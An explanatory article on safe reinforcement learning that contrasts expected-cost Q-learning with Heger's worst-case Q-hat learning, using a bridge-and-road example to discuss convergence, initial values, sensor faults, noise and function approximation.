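# Learning to avoid dangerous actions by remembering the highest cost

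## Why can an agent that minimises average cost still choose dangerous actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot or a program) learns how to behave by trying actions and seeing what they lead to, without being told the right answers. After each action, it receives a number and adjusts its behaviour. The number can be a reward, which the agent tries to make large, or a cost, which it tries to keep small. Changing the sign turns one into the other, but a cost is a more natural way to describe damage.

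Most methods in the field minimise average cost. An action can have a low average cost and still occasionally cause great harm, because many low-cost outcomes outweigh a rare high-cost one. This hardly matters in a video game, but it matters more in the jobs Law (2005) had in mind in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, such as collecting data on an unexplored planet, cleaning up toxic waste or controlling a biomedical device.

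### States, actions and costs

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) formulates it in terms of costs. At every moment the process is in one of a finite number of states, each describing the situation the agent faces. In each state the agent chooses from a set of actions. Taking action a in state s brings a cost c, which may be partly random, and moves the process to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

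A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of costs, and the standard figure is the total discounted cost:

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a cost once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 100 counts as 90 if it falls one step from now and as about 0.5 if it falls fifty steps from now. One reason for discounting is that it keeps the total finite. A cost of 5 at every step forever adds up to infinity, but the discounted total is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that discounting makes each round of the standard calculation shrink the remaining error, which may not happen without it. A task that is certain to end can do without discounting,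 since its total is finite anyway.

The total still depends on chance, so the standard theory uses its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The best policy under this expected-cost criterion has the lowest average total. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) call this criterion "risk-neutral" because it ignores the variance and all other aspects of how the totals spread around their mean.

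### How Q-learning finds the average

For each state and action, let Q*(s, a) stand for the expected total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy an equation that refers back to itself:

Q*(s, a) = c̄(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · min_b Q*(s′, b)

The first term on the right, c̄(s, a), is the average immediate cost. The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and uses the value of the lowest-cost action b available in each. An agent can choose its actions from the Q* values alone, because the best action in any state is the one with the lowest Q* value.

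The trouble is that the agent usually knows neither the probabilities nor the average costs. Q-learning, which Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, traces to the PhD thesis of Chris Watkins, gets round this by learning the values directly from experience. The agent keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. Every time it takes action a in state s, pays c and lands in s′, it changes that one entry:

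Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [c + γ · min_b Q(s′, b)]

The one-step estimate in square brackets is the cost just received plus γ times the lowest current estimate in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. If α is 1/n on the nth try of an action, the entry is the average of all the one-step estimates so far.

Jaakkola and colleagues explain that this gives the right answer, even though the agent never learns the probabilities, because it samples from the real process, where next states occur with their true probabilities. For any fixed set of estimates, the term in brackets is therefore correct on average, though wrong on almost every single occasion, and averaging removes the noise.

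In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. They use rewards instead of costs, so their update takes a maximum where the cost version takes a minimum. The proof requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state and action, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, such as 1/n. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this last condition may seem strong, but they see no way for any method to guarantee the best policy under a weaker one when outcomes depend on chance.

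### The bridge and the road

Suppose an agent has to cross a river repeatedly, either by a bridge or by a longer road. The bridge costs 1 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 it collapses and the crossing costs 100. The road always costs 5. Each trip ends on the far bank, so there is no next state, γ has no effect, and the one-step estimate is just the cost of the trip.

| Action | Cost if the bridge holds (0.99) | Cost if the bridge collapses (0.01) | Average cost | Worst cost |
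|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 100 | 1.99 | 100 |
| Road | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average cost of crossing the bridge is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, well below 5, so an agent that minimises expected cost always crosses it. Over a thousand crossings the bridge will collapse about ten times, but the agent will keep the same policy because the average already accounts for those collapses.

Suppose both table entries start at 0, α is 1/n, and the agent always takes the action with the lower estimate. It tries the bridge first and incurs a cost of 1. The road's estimate is still 0, so the agent tries the road next and incurs a cost of 5. The bridge now has the lower estimate, so the agent goes back to it. If the bridge first collapses on the 200th crossing, its average cost rises from 1 to about 1.5. This is still well below 5, so the agent takes the bridge again on the next trip.

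If the bridge instead collapses early, on the tenth crossing, the average jumps to 10.9 and the agent switches to the road. Fifteen more crossings without a collapse would bring the average back under 5, but an agent that always takes the action with the lower estimate never makes them, so it stays on the road. It avoids the danger only because its estimate for the bridge is too high. If it keeps trying both actions, as the convergence proof requires, that estimate settles at 1.99 and the agent prefers the bridge again, so more learning makes it less cautious.

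Q-learning finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, and at this river that policy uses the bridge. Any objection must therefore be to the criterion, not the learning rule. Expected cost discards how much the cost varies between crossings. The table of estimates reduces all experience of the bridge to a single number, 1.99, and a bridge that never fell down and cost exactly 1.99 every time would have the same entry.

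Law makes the same point with two actions whose rewards both average 100. The first gives 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 with probability 0.8. The second gives 210 or 190 with probability 0.2 each, and 33.3 with probability 0.6. An agent that compares only averages has no reason to prefer either, although the lowest reward is 50 for the first action and 33.3 for the second.

### Is the average really the wrong thing to minimise?

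Minimising average cost makes good sense when a choice is repeated many times. Over a thousand trips, the bridge costs about 1,990 and the road costs 5,000, and there is almost no chance that the bridge will cost more. The bridge is therefore the better choice for an agent that makes the trip very often and can recover from each collapse. The case is weaker over 24 trips, because a single collapse is enough to make the bridge cost more than the road, and the chance of at least one is about 21%. If a collapse destroys the agent, it makes no more trips and never benefits from the bridge's lower long-run average.

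A defender of expected cost can also argue that 100 is too low a cost for a disastrous collapse. If the cost were above 401, the bridge's average would exceed 5 and an ordinary expected-cost agent would take the road. This is a fair reply, and in many practical cases raising the cost may be enough. But the figure needed depends on how rare the accident is. If the probability of a collapse were 0.001 instead of 0.01, its cost would have to exceed 4,001. A designer who doesn't know the probability can't tell whether the penalty is large enough, and the reason for using reinforcement learning was that nobody knew the probabilities.

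In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) wrote that expected value "can be treacherous" as a criterion and proposed a counterpart to Q-learning that minimises the worst-case cost instead.

### Judging a policy by its worst case

Under the worst-case criterion, also called minimax, the best policy is the one with the lowest worst cost. A policy's worst cost is the highest total discounted cost that can occur with positive probability. (If the process never ends, each individual path may have probability zero, so the precise definition is the smallest number that the total exceeds with probability zero.) At the river, the worst cost is 100 for the bridge and 5 for the road, so the agent takes the road.

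The idea is older than reinforcement learning. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, an entry in an online archive on the history of mathematics, traces it to a 1939 paper in which the statistician Abraham Wald treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem and defined minimax rules for solving it. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, distinguishes solutions that minimise an average risk from solutions that minimise the maximum risk, which is much the same choice as the one at the river. When outcomes are expressed as gains, the rule is called maximin, and it selects the option whose worst result is best. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, writes that it has played a vital role in many disciplines since the 1940s.

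However, Wald takes the maximum over facts about the world that the decision-maker doesn't know, and his "risk" for each possible state of the world is an average loss. By contrast, the worst-case criterion ignores probabilities even when the agent knows them. At the river, it would give the same answer whether the bridge collapsed once in a hundred crossings or once in a million. García and Fernández distinguish "inherent uncertainty", which comes from chance in the process, from "parameter uncertainty", which comes from not knowing the process exactly.

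An agent that minimises average cost may choose a policy that is only slightly better on average but much worse in the worst case. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with three states and two policies, stated in rewards, so higher is better. The first policy has an expected total of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ. In the worst case, the first brings only 44 + 2γ, while the second still brings 310 + 2γ. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore lowers the average by 1 but raises the worst case by 266. The comparison is the same if the signs are reversed to turn the rewards into costs.

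For the river, the worst-case criterion gives the cautious answer. But an agent that uses it can still choose a dangerous action, because the criterion discounts later costs. Suppose that crossing the bridge costs 1 at once and that the damage of 100, when it happens, arrives k steps later. With γ = 0.9, the worst total is 1 + 100 × 0.9ᵏ. Once k reaches 31, this total falls below the cost of 5 for avoiding the bridge, so even the worst-case agent crosses it. The criterion also doesn't account for how much caution raises the average cost, which is why people have looked for criteria between the average and the worst case.

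### Two meanings of safety

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning, the field that deals with these problems, as learning that has to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two demands. The policy the agent finally learns should be safe, which a change of criterion addresses, and the agent should do no damage while it is still learning. Law remarks that reinforcement learning normally takes place over many reincarnations of the agent, which real life rarely allows. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández ask how to avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that exploration causes. An agent can meet either demand without the other. One that learns in a perfect simulator harms nobody while it learns, but may still learn to cross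 the bridge on every trip. Another agent may already prefer the road but explore in the common way, by taking a random action on one trip in ten. Half of those random choices are the bridge, so it crosses the bridge on one trip in twenty and suffers a collapse about once in every 2,000 trips for as long as it goes on exploring.

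## How does remembering the highest cost steer an agent away from danger?

By 1994 decision theorists had proposed many alternatives to expected value, but Heger pointed out that most reinforcement learning researchers had taken no interest in them. His paper gave two methods for minimising the worst-case cost instead. An agent can use dynamic programming if it already knows how its world behaves, or Q̂-learning (read "Q-hat learning") if it has to find out by acting. Heger's University of Bremen technical report from the same year also covers the dynamic programming method.

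### Planning for the worst outcome

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by calculation, without any trial and error. It uses the values of later states to work out the values of earlier ones. For the worst-case criterion, the values have to satisfy this equation:

Q̂*(s, a) = max over possible (c, s′) of [c + γ · min_b Q̂*(s′, b)]

Here Q̂*(s, a) is the highest total discounted cost that can follow action a in state s if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The maximum runs over every combination of cost and next state that has a positive probability. The equation for expected cost is the same, except that it uses a probability-weighted average instead of this maximum.

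Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, treat both equations as cases of a single model, which has one rule for summarising the possible next states and another for summarising the available actions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the first rule averages over the next states, while in Heger's version it takes the worst one. They work in rewards rather than costs, so their worst value is the lowest one, and changing the sign gives the maximum above.

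To solve the equation, the agent starts with any set of values, puts them into the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with the values that come out. Suppose none of the current values is wrong by more than 10. Taking a minimum or maximum can't push the error above 10, and multiplying by γ = 0.9 then cuts it to at most 9. The next round cuts it to at most 8.1, and so on. Littman and Szepesvári show that the equation has exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1.

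In the river example, each trip ends on the far bank, so one round is enough to find the worst costs: 100 for the bridge and 5 for the road.

Not every alternative to expected cost can be calculated step by step like this. Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, point to another criterion in Heger's paper, which subtracts a multiple of the reward's variance from its expected value. For costs, the agent would add the multiple instead. But the variance of a total depends on the differences between the next states' averages as well as the spread within each state, so the agent can't calculate it from one best number per state. The worst case needs only one number per state, because the highest possible total is the highest value of this step's cost plus γ times the worst total still to come.

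### The max and the min

An agent that doesn't know which outcomes are possible can't take a maximum over them. It can take a maximum over the outcomes it has met so far, and Q̂-learning does this one experience at a time. After taking action a in state s, paying c and landing in s′, the agent changes one entry in its table:

Q̂(s, a) ← max( Q̂(s, a), c + γ · min_b Q̂(s′, b) )

The second item inside the brackets is the one-step estimate from ordinary Q-learning. The agent keeps the larger of this estimate and the old entry, whereas ordinary Q-learning moves the old entry part of the way towards the estimate. When it acts, the agent chooses the action with the lowest entry.

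The agent can't control whether the bridge holds, so it uses the max to remember the highest cost estimate that any crossing has produced, even if later crossings go well. Each estimate takes the min over the actions in the next state, because the agent will be free to pick the best one it knows.

The rule needs both the max and the min. If the agent averaged instead of taking the max, the rule would become Q-learning. If it took a max instead of the min, it would assume that it will choose the worst action at every later step. It would then rate a river with a dangerous bridge and a safe road as badly as a river with only the bridge, and would avoid places where it could have been safe.

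When the method uses rewards instead of costs, the minimum and maximum swap places. The agent keeps the lowest estimate so far and assumes it will take the highest-valued action in the next state. Malfaz and Salichs use this form as one part of their own, less cautious method.

### One collapse at the river

When the agent faces only the river and both entries start at 0, it begins as the Q-learning agent did. It tries each route once, which sets the entries to 1 and 5, and then crosses the bridge on every trip. Each safe crossing produces an estimate of 1, which equals the bridge's entry, so the table doesn't change. Remembering the highest cost doesn't protect the agent from a cost that hasn't occurred yet.

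Suppose the bridge then collapses on the 200th crossing. The Q-learning agent crossed again on the next trip, but the Q̂-learning agent replaces the bridge's entry of 1 with max(1, 100) = 100. The road's entry is 5, so the agent takes the road from then on. Even if it crossed the bridge a thousand more times to experiment and the bridge held every time, the bridge's entry would still be 100.

The timing of the collapse determined what the Q-learning agent did next, but it makes no difference here. The entry becomes 100 whether the bridge falls on the tenth crossing or the 200th, and a second collapse doesn't change it.

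### How danger reaches earlier choices

So far the agent has learned to avoid the bridge while standing in front of it. It is often more useful to avoid a danger earlier, while turning back still has a low cost. Suppose the agent starts each day at home. It can stay in, which has a cost of 4 and ends the day, or set out for the river, which has a cost of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

The table below follows a Q̂-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero. When two entries are equal, the agent sets out rather than staying in, and takes the bridge rather than the road. It updates the entry for setting out as soon as it reaches the river, before it crosses.

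| Day | What happens | Set out | Stay home | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets out, crosses the bridge, pays 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Sets out, takes the road, pays 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Sets out, crosses the bridge, pays 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Stays home, pays 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 to 201 | Sets out, crosses the bridge, pays 1 each day | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 202 | Sets out, the bridge collapses, pays 100 | 0.9 | 4 | 100 | 5 |
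| 203 | Sets out, takes the road, pays 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 100 | 5 |
| 204 onwards | Stays home, pays 4 each day | 4.5 | 4 | 100 | 5 |

Before the collapse, the lowest entry at the river is 1, so setting out has a cost of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the agent goes. After the collapse, the lowest entry at the river is 5, so setting out has a cost of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That is more than the cost of 4 for staying at home, so the agent stays.

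An agent that minimises expected cost never reaches this conclusion. It values the river at 1.99, the average cost of the bridge, and setting out at 0.9 × 1.99 = 1.79, so it goes every day. The cautious agent's average cost is now more than twice what it needs to be.

For each action, the agent stores the highest one-step estimate, which includes the discounted value of the state the action leads to. If the table held the highest raw cost instead, the entry for setting out would still be 0 on day 204, because setting out itself has never had a cost, and the agent would leave home every morning. Raw costs would also understate the harm of small costs that repeat. An action that costs 3 and leads to a state that costs 3 at every step forever has a highest raw cost of 3 but a discounted total of 30. An agent that compared raw costs would choose it over an action with a single cost of 10.

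The value of setting out from the house is 4.5, which comes from the road and not from the 100 at the bridge, because the min selects the action with the lower cost. A danger that the agent can still avoid when it gets there therefore adds only the cost of avoiding it. If staying at home cost 4.6 instead of 4, the agent would set out every day and take the road, and it would be just as safe from the bridge. If the road were closed and the bridge were the only way across, the value of setting out would be 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.

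This works only if the last term of the update refers to the next state, s′. Malfaz and Salichs print Heger's rule with the present state, s, instead. This looks like a slip, since their own reward-based version of the rule uses s′, and Littman and Szepesvári's equation also takes its value from the next state. With s, the one-step estimate for setting out in the example would be 0 plus 0.9 times the lowest entry at home, which is the 0 for setting out. The entry would therefore stay at 0, and no collapse at the river could change what the agent does at home.

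### The extra trip after the accident

On day 203, the morning after the collapse, the agent sets out again. The collapse changed the entry for the bridge but left the entry for setting out at 0.9, because the agent corrects an action's entry only when it takes that action. So it has to walk to the river once more before it learns that setting out has become a bad choice. The extra trip does little harm here, because the road is open and the agent takes it.

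With the road closed, the delay would be dangerous. The agent would set out on day 203, arrive at the river, raise the entry for setting out to 90, and then have to cross the bridge a second time. If there were another stage between the house and the river, also with no way to turn off, the agent would make two extra crossings before it stayed at home. Each additional step between the agent's last real choice and the danger adds another crossing. An agent could avoid these extra crossings by recording the day's steps and replaying them from last to first, because the higher value would then reach the house in one pass.

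The agent also can't combine separate past experiences into a new estimate. Suppose that rain sometimes adds 3 to the cost of setting out. A rainy day before the collapse gives an estimate of 3 + 0.9 = 3.9, and the first dry day after the collapse gives 4.5. The true worst case is rain followed by the road, which comes to 3 + 4.5 = 7.5. The table holds only the 3.9 or the 4.5, with no separate record of the 3 to add to the river's new value. To learn the true worst case, the agent has to set out in the rain again, on any day after the river's lowest entry has risen to 5. In this example the underestimate is harmless, because 4.5 is already enough to keep the agent at home.

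### What the agent doesn't need to know

Q̂-learning has no learning rate, because it doesn't average. The agent adopts a new estimate completely if it is higher than the table entry and ignores it otherwise, which is like switching between learning rates of 1 and 0. Littman and Szepesvári's proof for rules of this kind relies on a similar idea. They analyse a process in which only the extreme experiences change the table.

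The agent also doesn't estimate probabilities. It doesn't count crossings, so its memory doesn't record whether the bridge collapsed once in ten trips or once in ten thousand. The worst-case criterion ignores probabilities, so the agent doesn't need them.

The agent also has no model of its world, which would record which states follow which actions and at what cost. Like Q-learning, it keeps one number for each state and action. Littman and Szepesvári describe an alternative in which the agent builds a model and runs dynamic programming on it. When only the worst case matters, even a crude model is enough. The agent can treat a next state as impossible until it has seen it happen, and its list of possible outcomes becomes complete as it encounters the rest. They note that learning a model makes better use of experience but takes more storage and computation.

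In the river example, a model could help the agent avoid the trip on day 203. The agent could recalculate on the evening of the collapse, find that setting out was now worth 4.5, and stay at home the next morning. With the road closed, the same calculation would spare it the second crossing. Heger's rule is simple, but an agent that follows it makes repeated trips towards a danger it has already met, which matters more for a robot on a real river than for a program in a simulator.

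Heger's rule has to start with estimates below the true worst-case costs, because an entry can rise but never fall. Littman and Szepesvári call this an optimistic start. Zero works if every true worst-case cost is above zero, as in the example. The agent tried the road on day 2 because an untried action, with its estimate still at 0, looks less costly than any action the agent has already tried. With an optimistic start and enough experience of every action, the entries converge to the true worst-case values under certain conditions.

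In 1990, Richard Korf published a search algorithm called LRTA*. An agent using it looks for a route to a goal, starting with estimates of the remaining distance that are too low and raising them as it moves. Littman and Szepesvári regard both Q-learning and Heger's rule as extensions of LRTA* to worlds where chance plays a part. Without chance, the average and worst outcomes are the same, so there is no need to choose between them.

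### When the table is only approximate

A table with one entry per state and action works for a small problem like the house and the river. For larger problems, agents often estimate the entries with a neural network or another function, and the estimates may never reach the true values. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) studied how much worse an agent performs when it acts on such estimates. Other researchers had recently studied this for expected cost. Heger extended their analysis to the worst case and showed how the two kinds of task are related.

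In the example, the two true values at the river are 100 and 5, so each estimate could be wrong by 47 and the agent would still take the road. At home the values are 4.5 and 4, so errors of 0.3 in opposite directions would send the agent out. That mistake would raise its worst-case cost by only 0.5, provided it still took the road at the river. If the road were closed, the values at home would be 90 and 4, so the same mistake would raise the worst-case cost by far more, but it would take far larger errors to cause it.

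### Other approaches in 1994

The proceedings of the 1994 International Conference on Machine Learning contain both Heger's paper and Michael Littman's paper on minimax-Q, a learning rule for two-player games in which both players move at once and one player's gain is the other's loss. The two rules take the worst case over different things. As Littman and Szepesvári describe it, minimax-Q has an entry for every state and every pair of actions, one for each player. The agent assumes that its opponent will make the most damaging reply, but it still averages over chance, using a learning rate as Q-learning does. Its best policy may have to be random, since an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. Heger's agent gains nothing by choosing at random, because the worst case of a random choice includes the worst case of every action it might pick. In the same year, Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons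 at Carnegie Mellon University made a similar criticism of planning, where the agent already has a model and uses it to choose actions. Planning methods usually maximised the chance of reaching the goal or minimised the expected cost, which assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk. Koenig and Simmons applied a utility function to the total cost, which lets a planner give large losses extra weight while still accounting for how likely they are.

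## When does the remembered cost become correct, and when does it stay wrong?

If all the entries in a Q̂-learning table start low enough, they rise to the true worst-case costs and stop there. But an entry that rises above its true value can't come down, so the agent may take a dangerous route because the safe one looks worse.

### Why there is only one correct table

The true values are the ones that satisfy the worst-case equation. Equations of this kind carry the name of Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Let V̂*(s) stand for the lowest of the Q̂* values in state s. The worst-case Bellman equation then becomes:

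V̂*(s) = min over a of max over possible (c, s′) of [c + γ · V̂*(s′)]

As before, "possible" means having a positive probability.

If γ is below 1, the equation has at most one solution, even though it refers back to itself. Suppose two sets of values both satisfied it, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. Putting both sets into the right-hand side would shrink that difference to at most γD, just as each round of dynamic programming shrinks an error. But solutions come out unchanged, so the largest difference would still be D, which is possible only if D is zero and the two sets are the same.

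The argument fails without discounting. Suppose the agent can also wait on the riverbank at no cost, and let x be the river's value. With γ = 1, the equation is x = min(x, 100, 5), which every number up to 5 satisfies. With γ = 0.9, it is x = min(0.9x, 100, 5), and the only solution is 0, the cost of waiting forever.

### How the entries climb to it

There is a short proof that Q̂-learning finds this solution if there are finitely many states, actions and possible outcomes, γ is below 1, the starting entries are no higher than the true values, and the agent keeps trying every action.

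The entries never fall, and they never exceed the true values. If every entry is at or below its true value now, the next one-step estimate adds a cost that can occur to γ times a figure that is either correct or too low. The true value is the highest such sum calculated with the correct figures, so the estimate can't exceed it. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

We still have to show that the entries don't stop rising before they reach the correct values. Let D be the largest shortfall in the table. Suppose the agent then meets the worst outcome of every action at least once. Each time, the lowest entry in the next state is too low by at most D, so the one-step estimate is too low by at most γD. The agent keeps that estimate or a higher one, so every shortfall is at most γD after this round and at most γ²D after another.

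If the table in the house-and-river example starts at zero, the largest shortfall is 100, at the bridge. The proof guarantees that the largest shortfall is at most 90 after one round, 81 after two and less than 10 after 22. Two rounds are actually enough to correct the whole table, because a day has at most two steps. The river's entries are correct after the first round, and the entry for setting out is correct after the second. Probabilities affect only how long a round takes.

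The agent has to keep trying every action, including crossing the bridge, only if the whole table must become correct. If it always takes the action with the lowest entry, its choices still become right in every state that it keeps returning to. The entries can't rise forever, so they eventually stop changing. By then, the entry for an action the agent keeps taking is at least as high as the worst cost that can follow from its own choices. The entry for an action it has given up may be too low, but it is no lower than the entry for the action the agent now takes, so switching back wouldn't reduce the worst cost.

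Suppose there were a second bridge with a toll, and the agent crossed it once without a collapse and recorded a cost of 8. Because the road costs 5, the agent would keep taking the road and never find out that the second bridge can collapse. The recorded cost would stay too low, but this would do no harm because the road would still be the better choice. An ordinary Q-learning agent that always takes the lowest entry has no guarantee that its wrong entries are harmless, as the example of the early collapse showed.

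### Generalised Markov decision processes

Littman and Szepesvári proved convergence with a longer proof that covers many kinds of task. They fitted both the average and the worst case into a single model, called a generalised Markov decision process. *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, a short restatement of the model, describes the rule for next states as the effect of the environment and the rule for actions as the action selection of an optimal agent. Other choices of these two rules give two-player games, or the agents George John studied, which have to keep exploring forever, for example by acting at random 5% of the time.

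Both rules must be non-expansions, meaning that changing each number in a list by at most D changes the result by at most D. The maximum, minimum, mean and median are all non-expansions, but the mode, or most common value, is not. The mode of 1, 1, 100 and 101 is 1, but changing the list to 1, 2, 100 and 100, which moves no number by more than 1, raises the mode to 100. Boltzmann averages, which weight each number by an exponential function of its own size, aren't non-expansions either, so a designer who replaces the maximum with one to make the rule smoother loses this guarantee.

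Littman and Szepesvári's convergence theorem separates the old entry's influence on each update from the influence of new information. The old entry's influence has to fade to zero in the long run, and the new information has to shrink the errors it brings in from other entries. In Q-learning, the learning rate makes the old entry's influence fade, but under Heger's rule the influence of an entry that is too high never fades.

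They therefore compare the real table with an imaginary one, in which the agent replaces an entry completely, but only when it meets the worst outcome of an action. With the signs changed from rewards to costs, if both tables start from the same low values, the imaginary entries never exceed the real ones, and the real entries never exceed the true values. The theorem applies to the imaginary table, so the imaginary entries converge to the true values. The real entries lie between the two, so they converge as well. Szepesvári and Littman published a longer account of the theory in 1999.

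The theorem also covers worst-case agents that build a model, provided that the model's list of possible outcomes ends up exactly right. An agent can achieve this by treating each outcome as impossible until it has happened. Statisticians often give unseen outcomes a small probability instead, to avoid ruling them out too early. An agent that did this at the river might give the road a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing. It would then put the road's worst cost at 100, the same as the bridge's, and would have no reason to prefer the road.

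### A starting value that is too high

Suppose a designer starts the bridge's entry at 0 and the road's at 150, perhaps believing that high estimates are cautious. The agent crosses the bridge, and the first collapse raises the bridge's entry to 100. That is still below 150, so the agent keeps crossing, and the bridge keeps collapsing about once every hundred trips. Forcing the agent to try the road doesn't help, because each road trip gives an estimate of 5 and max(150, 5) is 150. A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 1/n would correct the same mistake on its first road trip, because its first estimate replaces the starting value.

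Starting every entry at 150 is no better. No crossing ever costs more than that, so neither entry changes and the agent learns nothing about the routes. A starting value of 50 for the road does less harm at the river, because the agent still changes to the road after a collapse. But it raises the value of setting out from 4.5 to 45. If staying at home had a cost of 40, the agent would stay at home every day to avoid a trip with a true worst case of 4.5.

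A designer can find a safe starting value without knowing the true values. Zero may be too high if some actions bring gains, which count as negative costs. If γ = 0.9 and every step costs at least −2, the total discounted cost is at least −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, so every entry can start at −20.

### False readings and noise

A good starting value doesn't protect the agent from a faulty sensor. Suppose the agent has learned to take the road, with entries of 100 for the bridge and 5 for the road. One day the sensor wrongly registers a cost of 1,000 on the road, and the road's entry becomes 1,000. The agent goes back to the bridge and stays with it through every later collapse, so overestimating the road's cost has made it less safe.

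The fault can be rare. If it happens on one road trip in 10,000, the chance of at least one false reading is about 10% over 1,000 trips and 63% over 10,000. An agent that keeps taking the road long enough will almost certainly get a false reading and return to the bridge. If the same fault can occur there, the bridge's entry will reach 1,000 too, and from then on the table won't distinguish between the two routes.

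An error in the other direction is much less serious. If the sensor reports a cost of 1 when the bridge has collapsed, the agent misses that accident but can still learn from the next one.

In one sense the agent is right to remember a reading of 1,000. The reading has a positive probability, so it is the highest cost the agent can receive on the road, even though the road never causes that much damage. The designer could cap readings at the highest physically possible cost. But with a cap of 100, the false reading would still raise the road's entry to 100, the same as the bridge's.

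Correcting the road's entry by hand may not be enough either. While that entry stood at 1,000, the lowest entry at the river was 100. If the agent set out from home during that time, it raised the entry for setting out to 90. When the designer resets the road's entry to 5, the next estimate for setting out is 4.5, but the agent keeps the 90. The designer would have to find and reset every earlier entry the false reading affected. An agent with a model could delete the reading and recalculate all the values.

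Ordinary noise can keep pushing the remembered cost up even when nothing is faulty. Suppose the reported cost of the road is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest of 100 readings is about 7.5, the highest of 10,000 is about 8.9 and the highest of a million is about 9.9. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so the true worst case is infinite and the remembered cost never settles.

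With noise this small, the road's entry would take an enormous number of trips to reach 100, so the agent's choice at the river is safe. But the entry now depends partly on how often the agent has taken the road. If the agent had used one of two identical roads 10,000 times and the other 100 times, the one it had used more would probably look worse.

If the noise has a fixed limit, the entries settle, but the noise can still change which action the agent prefers. Suppose every reading may be too high by up to 1, and the agent must choose between ten steps that cost 1 each and a single step that costs 7. With γ = 0.9, the ten steps have a discounted total of about 6.5, so they are better. But the agent's table includes the largest error at every step, even if all ten errors would almost never occur together. This raises the total for the ten steps to about 13 and the cost of the single step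 to 8, so the agent chooses the single step.

### A bridge that has been repaired

The convergence proof also assumes that the world stays the same. If the road becomes dangerous, the agent adapts as soon as it meets the new worst outcome, but it never adapts when a danger goes away. Suppose engineers rebuild the bridge after the collapse so that crossing it always costs 1. The bridge's entry stays at 100, so the agent keeps taking the road at a cost of 5 per trip. Over a thousand trips, that adds up to 4,000 more than necessary.

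A Q-learning agent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 would recover if it kept trying the bridge. One collapse would raise its estimate from 1 to 10.9, and nine safe crossings would bring it below 5 again. A fixed learning rate gives recent experience more weight, which an agent needs in a changing world. But if the engineers have done nothing, the agent still forgets the collapse and returns to a bridge that can collapse again.

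One could add forgetting to Heger's rule. Suppose the bridge's entry loses 1% of its value on every trip, whichever route the agent takes. After a collapse, the entry falls from 100 to below 5 in 299 trips, and the agent tries the bridge again. If the bridge is now sound, the agent saves 4 on every later trip. If it still collapses once in a hundred crossings, the agent will cross it about a hundred times before the next collapse, then return to the road for another 299 trips. That is about one accident in every 400 trips. An agent that always takes the bridge has one in every 100, and an agent that doesn't forget has only one in total. The right rate of forgetting depends on how often bridges get repaired, and the costs of past crossings don't contain that information.

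### When a neural network replaces the table

Heger noted in 1996 that the estimates may no longer converge when a neural network replaces the table. The max in his rule makes this problem worse.

A designer usually trains a network by giving it a target for each experience and adjusting its weights to move its prediction towards that target. Under Heger's rule, the target would be the larger of the network's present prediction and the new one-step estimate. If the present prediction is too high, it becomes its own target, so training on that experience does not lower it.

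Such overestimates are hard to avoid because a network uses the same weights for many states. Suppose a sturdy stone bridge stands near the dangerous one, and the network represents both similarly. When the dangerous bridge collapses, training raises the estimate for that bridge towards 100 and may also raise the estimate for the stone bridge from 1 to 60. The agent then crosses the stone bridge safely. With Q-learning, the target would be 1, and after enough crossings the network would learn to tell the two bridges apart. With Heger's rule, the target is max(60, 1) = 60, so the safe crossing does not correct the error.

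The false cost of 60 can also spread. If the stone bridge is the only way on from some earlier state, that state's one-step estimate becomes 0.9 × 60 = 54, and the estimate for the state before it becomes 48.6. The network may then generalize these estimates to similar states.

A network's estimate can also become too low. Training on other parts of the task may pull the estimate for the dangerous bridge down from 100 to 3, below the road's 5, which could never happen to a table entry. The agent would then cross the bridge again, and it might take another collapse to restore the high estimate.

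### How much do wrong estimates cost?

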